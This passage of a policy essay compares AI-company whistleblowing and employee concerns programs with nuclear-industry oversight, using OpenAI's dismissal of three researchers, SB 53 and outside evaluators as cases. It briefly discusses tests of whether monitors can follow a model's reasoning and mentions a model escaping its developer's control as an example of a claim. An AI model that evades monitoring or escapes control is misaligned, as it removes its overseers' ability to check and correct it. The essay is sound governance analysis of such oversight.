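Another hotline would probably have made little difference. OpenAI already offered anonymity, no published account mentions the three researchers using the Integrity Line, and the dispute was about their contacts outside the company.

The two employees who warned about monitoring would have had more use for an ECP. They told executives, who responded to the concern themselves, as line managers do at a plant. A good ECP would have had someone outside the testing group examine the monitoring, written down a finding and asked for a response by a deadline. Under OpenAI's policy, a review could have ended once the Compliance team established that the right executives had considered the matter. An ECP still might not have delayed the tests, because it can't overrule executives.

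The most relevant safeguard for the dismissals is a board that reviews serious punishments before they take effect, as at Millstone and TVA. It would have asked whether OpenAI treated similar breaches the same way, whether each person had had a chance to answer each allegation, and whether their safety work had influenced the decision. If the three leaked secrets, a documented review would have made OpenAI's explanation easier to believe, and if they didn't, someone might have noticed in time that they had followed normal practice. OpenAI may have carried out such a review without announcing it. A board can also misjudge a case if the information it receives is wrong or incomplete.

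An outside investigator would have helped for the same reason. OpenAI was judging people who had helped investigate its security failure, so even a fair internal inquiry was likely to look self-interested. OpenAI could have used a holding period, keeping the three on full pay without access to its systems while the investigator worked. That would have protected its secrets as well as dismissing them did, at the cost of a few months' salary.

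Clear rules about outside contacts might have prevented some of the dispute. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with safety organisations. OpenAI's policy lets employees go to any government authority without telling the company, much as nuclear workers can go to the NRC. But Redwood Research and METR aren't government authorities, and SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to them.

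In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether policies protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups when internal channels had failed. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "Full", but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. An employee who saw the answer without the note might have thought that going to a safety group was protected too.

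### The arguments for and against

Few people who write about AI whistleblowing seem to draw on ECPs directly. AIWI, for example, assessed OpenAI's policy against Transparency International's principles, the EU directive and the Future of Life Institute's data. Most of the debate is about whistleblowing in general, though much of it applies to ECPs.

AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* makes the main case for better internal channels. AIWI expects employees to raise most risks inside the company first, so a weak internal channel is a serious gap even where the law protects reports to the government. More than 35 signatories have joined its call for companies to publish their policies, and AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust the ones they have. Current and former AI employees have gone further and asked for a verifiably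 anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

The National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. AIWI also cites Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people probably tell their employer first, so they would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each route without suffering retaliation.

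The companies' past treatment of employees is a better reason for caution, because AI employees are likely to judge an ECP by how their company treated people who complained earlier, as nuclear workers did. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes resignations over safety at OpenAI and a public dispute over contract terms that could stop former employees from criticising the company or cost them their shares. It also describes repeated conflicts at Google between managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

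OpenAI's policy contains an argument against handling AI safety concerns as an ECP would. It says that evaluating these concerns can require a lot of context, so people usually do best to raise them in ordinary research and product discussions. It also warns that people can disagree in good faith and that not everyone will be satisfied with the answer. The NRC also prefers that employees use ordinary channels, but it wants an alternative for those whose supervisor is the problem. OpenAI's informal review is a weak version of that alternative.

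### What limits the transfer

Anonymous reports at an AI company can be easy to trace. If five people run the tests that show whether monitors can follow an unreleased model's reasoning, a report that quotes one result has at most a handful of possible authors. SB 53 could make this worse, because a report of a catastrophic risk may have to come from the small group whose job covers such risks. OpenAI seems to let everyone use its anonymous channel, which increases the number of possible authors. AIWI praised this and recommended it to other companies.

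Disagreement about what counts as unsafe is a harder problem. The crew in the valve example can compare a closing time of 8 seconds with a limit of 10. Nobody has agreed on a similar limit for how well people must be able to monitor a model. Korbak and his colleagues argue that companies that depend on monitorability for safety shouldn't make changes that reduce it further. Another researcher could accept some loss in exchange for other safeguards, and an ECP investigator would have no standard for choosing between the two positions.

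Some concerns can be checked against a standard, because companies have published safety frameworks that list which tests they will run and when. An investigator can check whether the company ran a promised test, or whether a manager changed the result. Anthropic's anonymous channel covers roughly this kind of concern. Limiting a channel to such concerns would be as risky as limiting an ECP to "safety-related" ones, since the framework may omit a danger. For honest technical disputes, a formal process like the NRC's for differing professional opinions fits better than an investigation. Two or three experts from outside the team could write an opinion, and an executive who rejected it would have to explain why.

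Trade secrets limit who can investigate. A competitor could gain a lot from a new model design, and OpenAI had other reasons to worry about leaks. According to the Free Press Journal, the three dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. These concerns justify vetting outside investigators and restricting what they may publish, but not excluding them. OpenAI gave METR enough access to produce a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident, and Northeast gave Little Harbor unrestricted access to Millstone.

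The largest gap is that AI developers have nothing like the NRC's resident inspectors. A technician at a nuclear plant can speak to an inspector who knows the equipment. An AI employee in California can use the Attorney General's hotline, but whoever receives the report has to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that the state must be able to test a claim, such as one that a model has escaped its developer's control, and decide how to respond. The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, which would help, but one person can't regularly visit every large developer.

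Altman offered a partial substitute on 12 September 2026, when he publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators working inside OpenAI could learn its systems and hear about problems early, as resident inspectors do. But they would be there at the company's invitation, and the dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end or narrow METR's access. At Millstone, the company also paid its overseers, but it couldn't remove them without the NRC's agreement.

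The Democrats' letter asked for something closer to that arrangement. OpenAI had already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. That would give the company a reason to satisfy its overseers, as the shutdown did at Millstone. But OpenAI had imposed the pause itself and could decide when to end it.
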